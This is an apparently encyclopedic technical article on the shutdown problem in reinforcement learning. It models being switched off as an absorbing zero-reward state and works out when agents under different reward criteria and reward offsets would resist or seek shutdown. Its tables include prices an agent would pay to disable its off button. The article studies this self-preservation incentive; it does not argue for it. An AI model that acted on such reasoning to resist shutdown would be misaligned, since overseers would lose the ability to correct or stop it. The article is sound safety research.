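# Shutdown as an absorbing state: how total, discounted and average reward shape an agent's preference about being switched off

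## How shutdown is modelled in a Markov decision process

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a system called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives after each action. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the world moves in discrete steps and the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Researchers who ask whether such an agent would let people turn it off usually model "off" as a state with no exit and no reward. They can then calculate whether an optimal agent avoids that state. The answer depends on the rewards available elsewhere and on whether the designer adds up rewards over time, adds them with later ones given less weight, or averages them.

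Below, an agent "prefers" being on if being on has a higher value than being off under the designer's criterion and the agent acts on that criterion.

### A two-state example

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for landing in state s′ after that action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats under the chosen criterion.

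The smallest Markov decision process that can model shutdown has two states, on and off. At the start of each step, an agent that is on chooses whether to stay on or switch off. If it stays on, it earns r for that step and faces the same choice at the next. If it switches off, it stays off permanently and earns 0 for that step and every later one. Each action leads to its successor state with probability 1. The reward r can be any number, though r = 1 is convenient for calculation.

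*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines a state as a one-cycle if at least one action leads from it straight back to it with certainty, and as terminal if every action does. "On" is a one-cycle, since the agent can stay there forever, but it is not terminal. "Off" is both. A shutdown state is a terminal, or absorbing, state that represents the agent being off.

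Shutdown need not be modelled as a single state. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) uses a set of "safe states" that the agent cannot leave once it enters, which can include states where the agent has handed control to humans for the rest of the run. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) treats the two versions as equivalent because one can merge an absorbing set into one state. This works when every state in the set gives zero reward, but not when their rewards can differ. Thorstad bases an objection on this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), where he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander through but never leave. An agent in Dreamland interferes no more than one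 that is off, but it has many options, so arguments that count options give a different answer than they do for a single shutdown state.

### Where the zero comes from

The zero-reward absorbing state began as a way to use one formula for both tasks that end, such as a game of chess or a run through a maze, and tasks that go on without limit. Textbooks treat the end of an episode as entry into an extra state that leads only to itself and gives no reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a terminal state this way.

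Suppose the agent stays on for three steps at r = 1 and then switches off. Its rewards are 1, 1, 1, followed by zeros forever. Including the zeros leaves the total at 3 and doesn't change the discounted sum, but it lowers the average from 1 over the three steps to 0 over the infinite sequence. Anyone who carries this convention over from sums to averages therefore makes a substantive assumption about the value of being off.

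Zero is a reasonable choice. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains that learning algorithms have to set the value of a terminal state to zero because the agent takes no actions and can collect no rewards there. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death as the environment ceasing to send the agent any observations or rewards. They prove that, under this definition, every policy has the same value as it would in a world with an absorbing "death-state" of reward 0.

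Giving the shutdown state a reward of zero is still a modelling choice, because zero is good or bad only relative to the rewards available elsewhere. Martin and colleagues say that what the agent observes in the death-state is irrelevant, but that the reward there affects its behaviour. In their model, shifting all other rewards from above zero to below it makes the agent seek death instead of avoiding it. Turner and colleagues let the terminal state's reward vary like that of any other state, as does *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a proposal to give the agent, on shutdown, the reward it would have expected from carrying on. In the two-state example, that means a reward of r per step in the off state, which makes the two options exactly equal.

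Modelling shutdown as an absorbing state also assumes that nothing happens afterwards. In training, however, a new episode often begins once the old one ends. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) models this by redirecting the end state to the starting state, so that the average is taken over repeated episodes. An agent that reaches the end state in that model restarts instead of staying off permanently.

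### Total, discounted and average reward

Write R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on for the rewards at successive steps, and E for the expected value under a given policy from a given starting state. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, set out the three standard criteria:

- Total reward: the limit of E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_(T−1)] as the number of steps T grows without bound.
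- Discounted reward: E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.
- Long-run average reward, or gain: the limit of (1/T) × E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_(T−1)] as T grows without bound.

"Average reward" can also mean the lifetime average, which is the reward collected before shutdown divided by the number of steps before shutdown. Unlike the gain, the lifetime average leaves out the steps after shutdown. The definitions give the following values for the two-state example.

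| Plan | Total | Discounted | Long-run average | Lifetime average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on forever | diverges unless r = 0 | r/(1 − γ) | r | r (as a limit) |
| Switch off now | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined: no steps |
| Stay on for n steps, then switch off | nr | r(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) | 0 | r |

The third plan needs a step counter in the state, because a policy's action depends only on the current state. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, staying on forever has a discounted value of 10 and a gain of 1. Staying on for three steps has a total of 3, a discounted value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, a gain of 0 and a lifetime average of 1.

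Total reward is the most natural of these and the worst behaved. If the agent stays on forever with r = 1 at every step, the sum grows without bound, and with r = −1 it falls without bound. If the reward alternates between 1 and −1, the sum alternates between 1 and 0 and never converges. Under Dewanto and Gallagher's convention, an infinite limit does not exist, so it cannot be compared with a finite value or with another infinite one. Even if we rank a positive infinite total above any finite one, an agent earning 2 per step forever would be no better off than one earning 1.

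A finite total reward needs some guarantee that the process stops. Bounded rewards and a finite expected number of steps before shutdown are enough. For undiscounted problems with no fixed time limit, Grześ assumes a zero-reward absorbing goal that the agent can reach from anywhere, with negative rewards in all other states. These assumptions suit a maze, but if the absorbing goal is an off switch, the agent does best by reaching it quickly.

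Discounting removes the divergence and can be interpreted as a constant chance of shutdown. Suppose an agent earns reward r at each step until someone turns it off, which happens with probability p, the shutdown hazard, after each step. It earns the first reward for certain, the second with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on, for an expected total of r/p. With p = 0.1 and r = 1, the total is 10, the same as the discounted value at γ = 0.9. Dewanto and Gallagher state the general identity that a discounted sum equals an undiscounted sum with a constant hazard of 1 − γ. They add that this interpretation may be inaccurate when termination depends on states or actions. If an agent can tamper with its own off switch, termination depends on its actions, so a discount factor cannot replace a shutdown state that the agent can influence.

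The gain depends on where the agent starts, so *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) defines it separately for each starting state. An agent whose policy is to stay on has a gain of r if it begins on and 0 if it begins off. The gain also ignores anything that happens for only finitely many steps. Policies with equal gain can be ranked by their bias, the expected sum of the differences between the rewards received and the gain. Switching off now and switching off after three steps both have a gain of 0, but at r = 1 their biases are 0 and 3. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches gain/(1 − γ) plus bias. For the three-step plan, the discounted value therefore approaches 3, and is 2.71 at γ = 0.9 and about 2.97 at γ = 0.99.

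### Three questions about being off

"Does the agent want to be shut down?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

An agent prefers to be off if the value of being off exceeds the value of being on and continuing as well as possible, and it is indifferent if the two values are equal. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap, in which the agent ranks neither option at least as high as the other. Any small improvement to one option breaks indifference, but a gap can survive it. Gaps cannot arise under a criterion that assigns every plan a finite number. Exact indifference is also awkward to rely on because, as *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* points out, it often leaves undefined which action the agent will choose.

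An agent may also give up reward to change its chance of being switched off. Thornley imagines a shutdown button that the agent can leave alone, try to protect from being pressed, or try to get pressed. Suppose the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone and a 20% chance if the agent tries to protect it. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, being on is worth 10 and being off is worth 0, so the reduction is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 at the time the button is pressed or not, or 2.7 one step earlier. At that earlier step, the agent would give up any amount of reward below 2.7 to get the reduction. At γ = 0.99 the figure is 29.7. Under assumptions about consistent preferences, Thornley proves more generally that agents with even a little patience will in some cases sacrifice something early on to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

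An agent is indifferent on this second question if it would give up nothing to raise or lower the probability of shutdown. An agent can lack this indifference even if it is indifferent between being off and one particular way of staying on. Suppose the off state gives a reward of 1 per step, so that an agent earning 1 per step while on is indifferent between the two. Now suppose the agent can take an action that lowers its reward by 1 today and raises it to 2 per step from tomorrow, provided it is still on. Taking this action and staying on is better than being off, so the agent again has a reason to keep the button from being pressed. Thornley's proof covers this case too.

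An agent may also care when shutdown happens, given that it will. It is indifferent to timing if trajectories that reach shutdown after different numbers of steps n all have the same value. The third row of the table shows how this value depends on n under each criterion. The total and (for γ above 0) the discounted value change with n unless r = 0, while the gain is 0 for every n. At r = 1, however, never switching off has a gain of 1, so an agent that maximises gain can be indifferent about when it is switched off and still prefer never to be switched off.

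Evidence on timing can also obscure the answer to the second question. Gunter and colleagues measure safety partly by the expected number of steps before the agent reaches a safe state, and they warn that an agent that eventually shuts down may still resist for a while first. They also note that adding a small chance of shutdown to every transition would make any process pass such a test, but this would not be an adequate safeguard.

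The designer's aim is relevant to all three. Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that seeks shutdown is fairly safe but, as Gunter and colleagues remark, not very useful, since it turns itself off instead of doing its work. However, Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing shutdown from his own statement of the problem, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to switch it off.

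## Total and discounted reward: the effect of reward sign and discount factor

If an agent earns the same reward at every step while it is on and nothing once it is off, it prefers to stay on when that reward is positive and to be shut down when it is negative. The discount factor affects only how much it has to gain or lose. When rewards vary over time, an agent may choose shutdown at one discount factor and avoid it at another, and the policy with the highest discounted reward can have the lowest total reward.

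### A constant reward

In the two-state example, let V be the discounted value of staying on forever. The agent earns r now and faces the same situation one step later, so V = r + γV, which gives V = r/(1 − γ). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats the same constant reward as a geometric series. Switching off is worth 0. Since 1 − γ is positive, V has the same sign as r, so the agent stays on if r is positive and switches off if r is negative, whether γ is 0.1 or 0.999.

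Staying on for n steps and then switching off is never better than both switching off immediately and staying on forever, because its value, r(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), lies between their values, 0 and r/(1 − γ).

The discount factor changes how much staying on is worth. With r = 1, it is worth 1 at γ = 0, 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. This difference doesn't affect the agent's choice if it can choose freely between on and off, but it matters a great deal if the agent has to give up reward to avoid shutdown.

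The same holds for total reward over a finite horizon. With T steps left, staying on throughout is worth Tr and switching off now is worth 0, so again the preference depends only on the sign of r. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that a finite task doesn't need discounting, and that its values can depend on time because fewer decisions remain near the deadline. Here, an agent with r = 1 would lose 100 from shutdown with 100 steps left, but only 1 with one step left. It prefers to stay on at every step, but would give up less reward to do so as the deadline approaches.

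If r = 0, every plan is worth 0 under both criteria and the agent is indifferent. Any other constant reward, however small, gives it a preference. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, prove that if total reward is finite under every policy, the reward must be zero in any state that the agent keeps returning to forever. This includes an "on" state where the agent can remain indefinitely. In such problems, only rewards that the agent collects a limited number of times can give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Lee and Ryu note that recent reinforcement learning for language models fits this description, since it uses γ = 1 and gives a reward once, at the end of a response.

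Total reward also permits endless delay. In an example from Lee and Ryu, an agent can either move on and collect 1, or wait and collect 0. Waiting leaves the 1 available at the next step, so both actions have an optimal value of 1. An agent that picks any action with the highest value may therefore wait forever and earn nothing. If moving on means switching off, the agent can postpone shutdown indefinitely even though shutdown is rewarded. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, waiting is worth 0.99, so the agent moves on at once.

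### Adding a chance of shutdown

If someone switches the agent off with probability p after each step, its expected total reward is again r/p. If the agent also discounts future reward by a factor γ per step, it earns r and then, with probability 1 − p, faces the same situation one step later. Its expected discounted reward V therefore satisfies V = r + γ(1 − p)V, which gives V = r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). For r = 1 and p = 0.1, V is 5.26 at γ = 0.9 and 9.17 at γ = 0.99, compared with an undiscounted total of 10.

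If an agent survives each step with probability 1 − p, that probability multiplies its discount factor γ, so the agent chooses as if its discount factor were γ(1 − p). *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) interprets γ itself as the probability that the episode continues for another step. Dewanto and Gallagher give a person shutting down a robot as an example of what a discount factor can represent.

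An agent that can disable its shutdown button can in effect choose its own discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and a shutdown probability of p = 0.1 per step, disabling the button raises the effective factor from 0.81 to 0.9. One could model this with either an explicit shutdown state or a discount factor that depends on what the agent does. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) derives such a variable discount factor from seven axioms about rational planning.

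Treating a hazard as a fixed discount factor also requires the agent to know the hazard. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), a known constant hazard keeps an agent's choices between earlier and later rewards consistent as time passes. If the hazard is constant but unknown, the agent may discount hyperbolically, at a rate that falls as the delay grows, and its preferences may change over time.

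Uncertainty of this kind gives the agent more to lose the longer it runs, because each step it survives is evidence that the hazard is low. Suppose, in continuous time, that the agent's belief about the hazard rate follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 10, which has a mean of 0.2. If the agent earns a reward of 1 per unit of time and has no other discounting, its expected total reward is 10. After ten units of time without a shutdown, the mean hazard rate has fallen to 0.1 and the expected future reward has risen to 20.

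### What the agent would pay to disable the button

Suppose the agent can make a single payment at the start that reduces the hazard from p to zero. The most it would pay is the difference between the two values:

r/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − p)) = rγp / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − p))]

For r = 1 and p = 0.1 this gives the following prices.

| Discount factor | Value with the button working | Value with the button disabled | Highest price |
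|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 10 | 4.74 |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 100 | 90.83 |
| 0.999 | 9.91 | 1,000 | 990.09 |

While the button works, the agent's value cannot exceed r/p = 10, however close γ is to 1. Once the button is disabled, the value grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and almost all of that growth adds to the most reward the agent would give up to disable the button. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes that amount about 19 times larger.

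An agent that maximises total reward would pay up to 90 to cut the hazard from 0.1 to 0.01, since its expected total rises from 10 to 100. If we rank an infinite total above every finite one, it would pay any finite sum to remove the hazard entirely. (Long-run average reward behaves differently here, because a one-off payment disappears from the average.)

An agent that earns 1 per step may be unable to give up 91 at once, but it may be able to forgo reward over several steps. Suppose it must work for m steps to disable the button, earning nothing and still facing the hazard during that time. This is worthwhile if (γ(1 − p))ᵐ/(1 − γ) exceeds 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). The agent would work for up to 3 steps at γ = 0.9 and up to 20 at γ = 0.99. The total-reward agent would work for up to 21 steps to cut the hazard to 0.01, and for any number of steps to remove it.

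When r = −1 and the agent has no other way to switch off, the button is valuable to it. The agent would give up the same amounts of reward to stop someone else from disabling the button.

Thornley's theorem on patience doesn't depend on discounted sums. He argues that an agent whose goal is to discover facts should, to be even slightly useful, prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. If it also doesn't mind whether an idle step precedes shutdown, it would give up the 50 facts to prevent shutdown at the second step and discover the 101 instead. A discounting agent has the first of these preferences whenever γ exceeds 50/101, or about 0.495, so even an agent far more impatient than those in the lower rows of the table can have it.

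### When the discount factor changes the choice

Suppose that staying on costs the agent 1 per step for ten steps and then earns it 1 per step forever. The discounted value of staying on is

−(1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ) + γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) = (2γ¹⁰ − 1)/(1 − γ).

Staying on has positive value only if γ¹⁰ exceeds one half, which requires γ to exceed about 0.933. At γ = 0.9 the value is −3.03, so the agent switches off. At γ = 0.95 it is 3.95 and at γ = 0.99 it is 80.9, so the agent stays on. Under total reward, the agent stays on if the horizon is longer than 20 steps.

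The result here is the same whether the agent can switch off only at the start or at any time. Switching off partway through the first ten steps means taking negative rewards without reaching the positive ones, and switching off later means giving up positive rewards. The threshold discount factor rises with the length of the bad period, from 0.5 for one bad step to about 0.993 for a hundred.

A hazard can push the effective discount factor below the threshold. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1 it is 0.891, so the agent switches itself off at the start. If the agent could disable the button first, staying on would be worth 80.9, and it would give up any smaller amount of reward to do so. An agent that readily switches itself off while people control the button may therefore still have a strong motive to take that control away.

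In the mirror case, the agent earns 1 per step for ten steps and −1 per step forever after. If it can switch off only at the start, staying on is worth (1 − 2γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ), so the agent stays on when γ is *below* 0.933. At γ = 0.9, staying on is worth 3.03, even though every reward after the tenth step is negative. At γ = 0.99, it is worth −80.9, so the agent switches off immediately.

If the switch is always available, however, the discount factor does not affect the decision. Whatever its γ, the agent collects the ten good rewards and then switches off. This plan is worth 6.51 at γ = 0.9, 9.56 at γ = 0.99 and 10 under total reward. At γ = 0.9, the agent would give up as much as 6.51 − 3.03, or about 3.5, in reward at the start to keep the switch working. Whether patience makes an agent avoid shutdown therefore depends on when the rewards arrive and when the agent can act.

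### When discounted and total reward disagree

Practitioners often train agents on discounted reward and then judge them by total reward. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap Between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail badly, using an example with a starting state, a middle state and a terminal state, which we can read as shutdown. In the starting state, the agent loses 1 whether it stays there or moves to the middle state. In the middle state, it can lose 1 by entering the terminal state or earn γ by returning to the starting state.

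With a terminal value of zero, looping forever has a discounted value of 0 from the middle state, while entering the terminal state is worth −1. An agent maximising discounted reward therefore loops forever and avoids shutdown. Without discounting, each circuit adds −1 + γ, which is negative, so the total reward from looping is minus infinity. Leaving through the middle state gives a total of −2 from the start state, so total reward favours reaching shutdown as soon as possible.

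As Yin and colleagues emphasise, this happens however close γ is to 1. But the reward for returning to the start is itself γ, so raising the discount factor also changes the problem. If we fix that reward at 0.9, looping from the middle is worth (0.9 − γ)/(1 − γ²), and the agent leaves once γ exceeds about 0.966. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a general result, going back to David Blackwell, that every finite Markov decision process has a critical discount factor, and some policy is optimal at every discount factor from there up to 1. The example therefore shows that no single γ is safe for all problems, but it isn't a fixed problem in which every γ fails.

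One remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to change the terminal value. In their example, setting it to 2/γ makes leaving from the middle worth −1 + 2 = 1, which beats the loop. For a constant reward r and a terminal value v, the discounted value of staying on for n steps before termination is

r/(1 − γ) + γⁿ(v − r/(1 − γ)).

If v is below r/(1 − γ), a longer run is better. If v is above it, a shorter run is better, and if the two are equal the agent is indifferent to timing. A terminal value of zero therefore gives the same ranking as total reward whenever the reward is constant, whichever its sign. The trouble in the three-state example comes from rewards that vary. (In one version of the paper, the theorem on constant negative rewards omits the reversal below the threshold, apparently by a slip, since the formula and the authors' own experiment both show it.)

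Yin and colleagues tested the threshold with two standard learning algorithms, DQN and A2C, at γ = 0.99 and with a limit of 500 steps per run. In CartPole, the agent earns 1 per step for keeping a pole balanced on a cart. With a terminal value of zero, runs grew to the full 500 steps. With a terminal value of 100.1, just above the threshold of 100, A2C ended its runs within ten steps. DQN's runs lasted more than 100 steps but were still shorter than with a terminal value of zero. In Acrobot, the agent loses 1 per step until it swings a jointed arm up to a target height. Runs fell below 100 steps with a terminal value of zero and stayed near 500 with −100.1. The terminal value therefore changed the agents' behavior in the direction the calculation predicts, though the effect was weaker for DQN.

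The paper also includes a random ten-state problem where ordinary steps earned between 0.1 and 0.2 and entering the terminal state earned 20. Total reward favours running forever. At γ = 0.99, though, running forever is worth only 10 to 20, so an agent with a terminal value of zero does better by terminating and taking the 20, even though every reward is positive. A sufficiently negative terminal value corrected this in training. By the paper's formula, it had to be below about −2,180, and lower still if the agent might fail to reach the terminal state quickly.

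This correction may be sensible for a game or a robot that should keep going. But if the terminal state is shutdown, it gives the agent a very large incentive to resist. Agreement between discounted and total reward is a standard of performance, and it can conflict with the designer's wish to be able to turn the agent off.

The other remedy adjusts the rewards in recorded runs so that runs with higher totals also have higher discounted sums. It spreads each adjustment evenly over the rewards in a run. In simulated control tasks this improved learning at γ = 0.97, and in the lunar-landing tasks the results became comparable to those at γ = 0.99. The adjustment can change the sign of individual rewards and, because it is a form of reward offset, can also change an agent's preference about shutdown.

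In later work, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) examines tasks in which the reward comes at the end. It treats a language model as an agent that earns 1 for a correct answer and then enters a zero-reward absorbing state. With γ = 1, the agent has no reason to finish early. With γ below 1, it does, and if γ is too low it will accept a lower chance of success to finish sooner. For instance, one policy might succeed 80% of the time in two steps, while another always succeeds but takes three or four steps with equal probability. In their model, the reliable policy has the higher discounted value only if γ exceeds about 0.86.

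Ayoub and colleagues prove that for γ close enough to 1, the optimal policy under discounting has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful runs. In their tests on grade-school mathematics problems, discounting cut the average response of one 7-billion-parameter model from 218 to 170 tokens, with accuracy unchanged at 91.1%. With a smaller model, stronger discounting shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds the same bias towards early success when episodes can end early. If every episode has the same length, discounting multiplies a reward given at the end by the same factor under every policy, so the optimal policy doesn't change.

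Ending a response can be modeled as entering an absorbing state, as shutdown is, though the two are not the same. If an agent earns rewards along the way, discounting reduces what it loses by stopping, but if the reward comes when it stops, discounting gives it a reason to stop early.

### Strong discounting as a source of indifference

The table suggests that giving an agent a low discount factor is a simple way to make it stop caring about its button. At γ = 0, the agent would give up no reward to disable the button. Thornley considers training impatient agents with a time-discounted reward function and calls the approach promising, though he expects any degree of patience to make the agent either less useful or less safe.

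Even at γ = 0, the agent is indifferent to shutdown only if it comes after the current step. If switching off means giving up this step's reward, the agent will refuse when r = 1 and comply when r = −1. When γ is close to 0, the choice depends almost entirely on the next reward. In the ten-step example, every agent with γ below 0.933 would quit at the start, so a designer who chose strong discounting to prevent resistance might get an agent that switches itself off whenever a task begins with negative reward.

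For any γ above 0, the agent will give up some reward to disable the button if r and p are positive, and the most it will give up grows in proportion to r. At γ = 0.5, that maximum is only 0.18 when the agent earns 1 per step, but 18 when it earns 100. Even the agent that earns 1 per step will disable the button if doing so loses it almost no reward. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár about reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown. The theorem holds only when γ is sufficiently high, so it doesn't establish whether an agent with a low γ will leave the button alone.

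The same discounting makes the agent less useful, because γᵗ scales down everything t steps ahead, including both the value of surviving and the value of finishing a task. Dewanto and Gallagher give a formula for how far ahead a discounting agent effectively looks. If rewards are at most 1 per step, everything after step 5 adds at most 0.1 to the discounted value when γ = 0.5. The same limit of 0.1 applies after step 44 when γ = 0.9 and after step 688 when γ = 0.99.

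Suppose a project reduces an agent's reward by 1 now and increases it by 10 in twenty steps, with no risk of shutdown in the meantime. The agent will take it on only if its discount factor γ exceeds about 0.891. At that discount factor, an agent that earns 1 per step and has a 0.1 chance of being shut down at each step would give up as much as 4.1 in reward to disable its shutdown button. A designer who wants an agent to take on such projects therefore has to accept at least that much incentive to resist shutdown.

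How far ahead an agent with a given γ looks also depends on the length of a step. An agent that acts once a second with γ = 0.99 gives a reward one minute away a little over half its full weight, and a reward one hour away practically none. It would give up almost nothing to prevent a shutdown an hour away, but it also has no reason to start work that earns reward only then.

Strong discounting might still be useful where interfering with the button is slow or requires the agent to give up a lot of reward. In the earlier example, an agent with γ = 0.9 would not spend four steps disabling it. As Thornley puts the problem, people would have to ensure that manipulating the button always requires the agent to give up more reward than it is willing to. This is harder to ensure when the agent is more capable, because it may find methods that sacrifice less reward, or when it has more reward at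 stake.

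## What happens when a constant is added to every reward

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best if the agent can never be shut down. But if it can be shut down and the shutdown state keeps its reward of zero, the constant can turn an agent that avoids shutdown into one that seeks it. Designers can introduce such a constant without noticing, because several popular methods for learning rewards leave it undetermined and some learning algorithms add one.

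### Why the zero matters

In a process that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward increases every policy's discounted reward by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Since every policy gains the same amount, their ranking doesn't change. The ranking by total reward also stays the same if every run lasts exactly T steps, because every policy then gains Tc.

If the reward in the shutdown state stays at zero, the agent collects the added constant c only while it is on. Staying on for n steps adds c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) to the return, so a positive c favours longer runs and a negative c favours shorter ones. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9 and r = 0.5, staying on forever is worth 5 and switching off is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward the agent earns while on lowers the value of staying on to −5, so the agent switches off. If the designer also subtracts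 1 from the reward in the shutdown state, being off is worth −10, and staying on is again better by 5.

Unlike adding a constant, multiplying every reward by a positive number can't change the agent's preference, because zero stays at zero. With r = 50 instead of 0.5, staying on is worth 500 and the agent still prefers it.

An offset can also change how an agent does a job that ends in shutdown. Suppose rewards are not discounted. A careful job takes five steps and gives a reward of 10 at the end, while a hurried job takes one step and gives a reward of 6. The agent can also idle for a reward of 0 per step or switch off at once. Adding c to every reward makes the total 10 + 5c for the careful job and 6 + c for the hurried one. If c is positive, the agent does best to idle forever. For c between −1 and 0 it does the careful job, and for c between −6 and −1 it does the hurried one. Below −6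 it switches off without doing either.

Some offsets come from the learning algorithm. One family of algorithms adds a term to the reward that depends on how far the agent's policy is from a reference policy. If the reference policy picks uniformly among four actions, this term includes the logarithm of 1/4, about −1.39, times some weight at every step. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with ordinary discounting, such a constant only adds a fixed amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ). In a model with an absorbing state, it accumulates only while the agent survives, so it acts as a penalty on each step of survival.

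### Death in universal agents

The clearest theorems about this effect concern AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it to prove what very general reward-maximising agents would do. AIXI predicts what it will observe next by averaging the predictions of a vast class of environment models, giving simpler ones more weight.

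Some of these models stop producing predictions, and no algorithm can filter them all out. A model's probabilities for the next percept (the next observation and reward together) may therefore sum to less than 1. Such a model is called a semimeasure. For example, a model might give one percept a probability of 0.5 and the only other possible percept 0.3, leaving 0.2 unassigned.

Martin and colleagues read the missing 0.2 as the probability that the agent dies at that step. They prove the equivalence with a zero-reward death-state mentioned earlier (their Theorem 5) by building a second environment that adds a "death-percept" with a reward of 0. This percept occurs with exactly the missing probability and then repeats forever.

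A policy's value is a sum over possible futures of discounted reward times probability. Futures without the death-percept have the same probability in both environments. Futures that contain it add only terms with a reward of 0, so the two sums are equal for every policy.

Theorems 7 and 8 concern an agent that knows its true environment and can take an action that is certain to kill it immediately. That action has a value of 0. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent has no interesting choice to make. If no reward is negative, that nonzero value must be positive, so the agent doesn't take the fatal action (Theorem 7). If every reward is negative, any action that leaves some chance of survival has a negative value, so the agent takes a fatal one (Theorem 8).

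Both results are about certain death, and neither covers rewards of mixed sign. An agent with only non-negative rewards may still choose to risk death. With γ = 0.9, suppose it can either earn 0.4 per step in safety or take a single 50% risk of death and earn 1 per step if it survives. The safe option is worth 4 and the risky one 5, so the agent prefers the risk.

Shifting the reward scale normally makes no difference to a universal agent, but it does here because the agent's model contains no reward for death. If a designer shifts all rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0, the value of death doesn't shift with them, so death goes from the worst possible outcome to the best. To prevent this, the designer would have to add an explicit death-state and set its reward. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device.

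An agent that has to learn about its environment can become badly overconfident about survival. Suppose it starts out giving equal weight to two models that are identical except that one has a 10% chance of death per step and the other has none. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky model by 0.9, so after 20 steps it gives that model a probability of about 11%. This happens even if the risk is real, because the only evidence that would favour the risky model is the agent's own death, which it can't observe. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the probability of death goes to zero along the course of action it actually takes.

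This qualifies the earlier point that an agent uncertain about its hazard has more to lose the longer it runs. As it runs, it also comes to think shutdown is less likely, and as its estimate of the hazard goes to zero, so does the most reward it would give up to remove the hazard.

The overconfidence doesn't extend to actions the agent has never tried. In another of Martin and colleagues' examples, AIXI can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it learns nothing that would make jumping look safe. By the same reasoning, an agent with positive rewards might ignore a hazard it had survived many times and still avoid an off switch it had never touched.

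### Missing probability as ignorance

A model can stop making predictions without implying that anything happens to the agent. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the probability missing from the model's predictions tends to match a real chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next.

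Their agent considers every complete probability distribution consistent with the model, including those that assign the missing probability to the worst possible continuation. It judges a policy by its lowest expected value across these distributions, so the missing probability in effect counts as receiving the lowest possible reward forever. This gives the same values as the death reading if the lowest possible reward is zero, but otherwise the two can differ.

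Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the process has a 50% chance of ending before the reward arrives. The first reward has weight 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. They calculate the values under the death reading for the original rewards and note that the ignorance reading gives action 2 a higher value. The other values below follow from their definitions.

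| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Death: always action 1 | Death: always action 2 | Ignorance: always action 1 | Ignorance: always action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.33 | −2 | −1.67 |

Under the death reading, subtracting 1 from both rewards changes the better policy from action 1 to action 2. Under the ignorance reading, action 2 is better by 0.33 in every row. Adding any constant leaves this gap unchanged because each distribution the agent considers describes an endless sequence of rewards. The constant therefore shifts every distribution's expected value by the same amount, including the lowest.

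Theorem 8 therefore doesn't carry over. An agent with rewards between −1 and 0 would treat missing probability as a reward of −1 forever, the worst possible outcome, so it would have no reason to seek it.

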